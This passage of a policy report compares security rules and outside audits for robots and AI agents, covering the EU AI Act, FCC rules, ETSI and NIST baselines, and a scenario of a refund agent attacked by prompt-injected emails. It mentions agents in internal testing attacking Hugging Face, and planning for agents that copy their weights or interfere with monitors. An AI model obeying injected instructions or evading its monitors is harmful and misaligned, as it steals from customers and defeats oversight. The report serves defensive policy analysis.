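An economic motive doesn't make the security argument false. Factories in the United States would reduce one of the two stated risks, dependence on foreign suppliers, but would do much less about the other, the risk of attacks. If a maker whose robots all share one key moves its assembly line from Hangzhou to Texas and keeps the same software, the robots will still share that key.

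### American robots and other American rules

A robot that passes the Buy American test needs only the ordinary FCC authorisation, which does not include a penetration test. The Covered List would not stop its maker from selling it with a default password on the safety controller or with software that accepts unsigned updates.

Another FCC rule, in force since 13 October 2026, can block devices that contain processors or similar components from companies named on the list. The FCC used it that month against a dashboard camera and a video transmitter with chips from a Huawei subsidiary. The rule applies wherever the device is built, but it too depends on who produced the component, not on how secure it is. The FCC has also asked for comments on requiring hardware and software bills of materials. A software bill of materials would reveal outdated components, but not a shared key or a missing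 login.

No general federal rule appears to require a security test for an ordinary mobile robot before sale. In 2024, the FCC adopted the Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary labelling scheme for connected consumer devices that provides for laboratory testing. California has required "reasonable" security features in connected devices since 2020, but does not require a test before sale.

The requirements are stricter for medical devices. Since 2023, makers seeking approval for an internet-connected medical device have had to give the Food and Drug Administration a software bill of materials, a plan for handling vulnerabilities and evidence of secure development. The agency's guidance also recommends penetration testing. An internet-connected surgical robot may therefore undergo a closer security review than a humanoid robot that works among patients and visitors in the same hospital.

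## Security rules and outside audits for AI models and agents

A customer service agent that looks up bills and pays refunds has no motors or radio, so neither machinery law nor the FCC's Covered List applies to it. Its security depends on the company that trained the model, the company that built the agent around it, and the business that decides which accounts and tools the agent may use. Most of the new rules apply to the company that trained the model.

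### High-risk systems under the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must declare how accurate it is, make it resilient to errors and faults, and protect it against outsiders who try to change its behaviour. This includes protection against adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality. The article does not name prompt injection, but an email containing an injection is an input designed to make a model err, so a provider could hardly argue that the article excludes it.

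Stand-alone systems were originally due to meet these duties in August 2026. They now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028. The Commission's first draft would have let it adjust the dates later, but Linklaters' *Omnibus Agreement* reports that lawmakers removed this power.

According to Cooley, a type of system lawfully on sale before its deadline need not meet the new duties until its design changes significantly. A recruitment agent released in November 2027 could therefore avoid Article 15 for years. The length of this exemption will depend largely on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change, because companies may do that several times a year.

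Outside checks will be rare even after the deadlines, because providers assess most stand-alone high-risk systems themselves. The main exception is for some biometric systems. The Act also classifies systems by their purpose, regardless of what they can access. An agent that can change a customer's bank details therefore usually isn't high-risk, although one that assesses loan applicants is.

### The most powerful models

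Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models with simulated attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers that hold them. An open licence does not automatically exempt a developer, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

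Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Under its safety and security chapter, developers should use independent outside evaluators unless their model is at least as safe as one already evaluated, or they searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

The code also divides responsibility for risk within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis, describes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Separating these roles could prevent a team that wants to finish an experiment from deciding alone whether an alarm matters.

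A legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), identifies a gap in the Act's coverage of models before release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, and OpenAI's agents were in internal testing when they attacked Hugging Face. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines count that life from the start of the main training run. This reading works for a model that its developer later sells, but is less convincing for one that never leaves the laboratory.

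### The Commission's first information requests

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents and access to models, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Before August, it depended on developers cooperating voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without getting access to it.

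The EU's AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which is too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August.

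Mondaq describes two sets of requests from the Commission. In one, the Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models how they protect those models from physical, human and AI-related risks, what outside evaluations they use, and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Some press reports merge the two, which can give the impression that the Commission questioned more than 30 companies about security. The Commission has not published that number or named the recipients.

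Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that some developers received no request because the Commission had already held close talks with them. Relying on informal talks saves time, but a company has a stronger reason to be accurate when it answers a formal request, because it risks a fine for a misleading answer.

On 11 October, Arab48 reported that the Commission was still reviewing the replies, and noted that a request does not mean a company has broken the law. The replies are the developers' own accounts. To check them, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, and it has opened a channel for employees to report violations anonymously. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) quotes Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, who expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He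 argues that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

### What the technical baselines ask for

The AI Act leaves most technical details to standards and guidance. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, is a European standard adopted on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it in turn. Among other things, it requires companies to:

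- give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs, and assess the risks of those permissions
- test models and systems for security before release, and again before deployment
- log the actions of the system and its users.

The standard is voluntary. The Estonian standards body EVS lists no EU law as associated with it, so following it does not appear to create a legal presumption that a system complies with the AI Act. The standard recommends independent security testers but does not require them, and it lets companies weigh the cost of a countermeasure against their own tolerance for risk, so two companies could both follow it and have very different protection.

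On 27 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten principles for agents' identities in a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026; summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*). Under these principles, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current technology does not yet fully meet all ten principles, and a full practice guide is still to come.

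According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, NIST suggested in an earlier post, from August, that someone approve a "flight plan" of permitted actions in advance and that the agent be stopped if it departs from the plan. This is meant to keep people from approving actions by reflex. A flight plan resembles CaMeL's fixed program, but it limits what an agent may do without necessarily fixing each step.

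NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published on 16 October, responds more directly to the year's incidents. (American agencies now call AI "super intelligence" under an executive order from September.) Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for companies that train or test highly capable agents. The practices include restricting agents' network access to approved destinations through a monitored gateway, testing controls before relying on them, and starting or resuming a training run only if senior leaders accept the risk. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies also recommend having independent auditors assess controls and monitoring.

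These practices define an incident as a significant "uninstructed" action by an agent. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that an action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed, so the definition doesn't cover a refund agent that obeys a thief's email. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security company also complains that the recommended monitoring leaves out the identities and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. NIST's identity principles, which followed eleven days later, fill part of that gap.

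Most of these requirements are standard for securing ordinary business software, such as a payroll system. The exception is planning for an agent that may copy its own model's weights or interfere with its monitors.

### Outside checks compared

None of these baselines obliges a company to let an outsider in. A few laws and promises go further.

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires annual third-party audits from 2028. Huxiu notes that the act mentions both developing and deploying models, although its main disclosure duties begin only at deployment. Models can still be in use for months before an audit. The average would be six months if a developer released models evenly through the year and an auditor visited once.

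California's AB 1405, in the version the state Assembly passed in 2025, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish their details and accept reports of misconduct. The register would help developers and customers avoid disreputable auditors, but it would not by itself require anyone to commission an audit.

Six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

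Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies embed outside evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match that commitment, the news agency ANI reported.

The table also includes the AI Office for comparison. "Unconfirmed" marks terms for which this report has no firm public evidence of what an auditor or evaluator will get.

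| Check | Who is covered | What the reviewer may see | Who appoints and pays | What the public learns | Power to stop deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Documents and the model | The Commission | Some enforcement measures | Yes, it can restrict a model's availability |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Developers of frontier models | Unconfirmed | Probably the developer | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
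| California register | Auditors | No access of its own | The audited company would normally hire the auditor | Auditors' details | None through the register |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Unconfirmed | Probably the company | Unconfirmed | No legal power |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | No legal power |

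The audit's terms are unconfirmed, and they matter more than the label "audit" because they determine what the auditor can check. An auditor who may read only policies can confirm that a company has a rule about shared credentials, but needs the access logs to find out whether the company's agents share them.

### Who can judge a model best

Developers have a strong claim to know their systems best, because they have the weights, the training history and every log, and can repeat a test on each new version. An outsider has to learn all this in a short time. METR's investigators, for example, had six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. Outside involvement can also cause problems, as in the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

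But knowledge doesn't help if a company has reasons to ignore it. Stopping the evaluation after the alarm in June would have delayed OpenAI, and someone else suffered the damage from continuing. An outside reviewer with no stake in the release has less reason to explain away an alarm.

That advantage disappears if the reviewer depends on the company for its next contract. The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment on factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true emissions were usually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced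 their pollution.

The experiment changed several things together, so it does not show how much each contributed. An AI audit is also harder to repeat than a measurement of chimney emissions. Still, the result suggests checking who selects and pays an AI auditor before checking how many items the audit covers. The White House accord and the Illinois audits will be less independent than they sound if each company can switch to a more lenient auditor the next year.

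Embedded evaluators would have more time than METR had to learn how a company works, but daily contact with the people they evaluate could make them less independent. Fixed terms, pay from a common fund and a right to publish disagreements would help, though a company that hosts evaluators voluntarily can still remove them.

Competence is a separate problem. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported in June that 40 of the office's staff worked on AI safety. These staff have to cover every major developer, with support from a scientific panel of 60 experts and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Private auditors also vary in skill. Even the best professional in Lin and colleagues' penetration tests missed most of the flaws, so a clean report from one auditor is limited evidence of security, even when the auditor is honest.

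Wider access also creates a security risk, because an auditor with a copy of a model's weights is one more target for thieves. Journalists have asked how the Commission would protect any access it gets. Letting auditors run their tests on the developer's computers reduces the risk of theft, but they still need to be able to choose the tests and keep the results.

A sensible arrangement would have the developer run most tests and outsiders choose some of them, repeat a sample and read the original logs, so that neither side alone could decide what counts as a pass.

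### One agent in three countries

Suppose an Irish company builds a customer service agent on an American developer's model and sells it to phone companies in Germany, Japan and Illinois. The agent reads customers' emails, looks up their accounts and pays refunds. The German company limits refunds to €50, while the Japanese one allows the equivalent of €5,000 because its managers don't like waiting for approvals.

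| Part | Reviews that reach it | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model | AI Office under Article 55; Illinois audit from 2028; accord auditors and embedded evaluators if the developer takes part | The tools and permissions that other companies add |
| The agent as sold | The Irish company's own tests; Article 15 only if the agent has a high-risk use | Settings that each customer changes |
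| Each phone company's settings | Its own tests; privacy authorities, often after a complaint or breach | Hostile emails combined with that company's refund limit |

Which authority supervises an agent in the EU depends on whether the same company developed both the agent and its model. Because the Irish company did not train the model, national authorities supervise its product. If the American developer sold the same agent itself, the AI Office would normally supervise both the model and the agent. The Irish company can also complain to the Commission if the developer withholds information that it must share under the AI Act.

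Suppose each phone company receives 50,000 emails a day, of which one in 1,000 contains a hidden instruction to pay a refund. If these attacks succeed 0.21% of the time, the rate OpenAI measured for GPT-6 Astra, each company will suffer about 38 successful attacks a year. If each one obtains the maximum refund, the German company would lose about €1,900 a year and the Japanese one about €190,000, even though an audit of the model would give the same result for both.

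Security rules and audits still don't fully cover the combination of model, tools and permissions that each customer uses. ETSI asks businesses to test a system before deploying it, with the developer's support, and NIST's principles would limit the agent's access, but both are voluntary. European privacy law requires suitable security and regular testing but doesn't generally require an outside audit. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice from 2 November, still lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

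The phone companies can close much of the gap themselves. Each can have someone send hostile emails to its own version of the agent, using test accounts, and repeat the test whenever it adds a tool, raises a limit or receives a new model. Its contract should require the Irish company to provide the earlier test results and advance notice of model changes. The Japanese company could also lower its refund limit immediately, without waiting for an audit.
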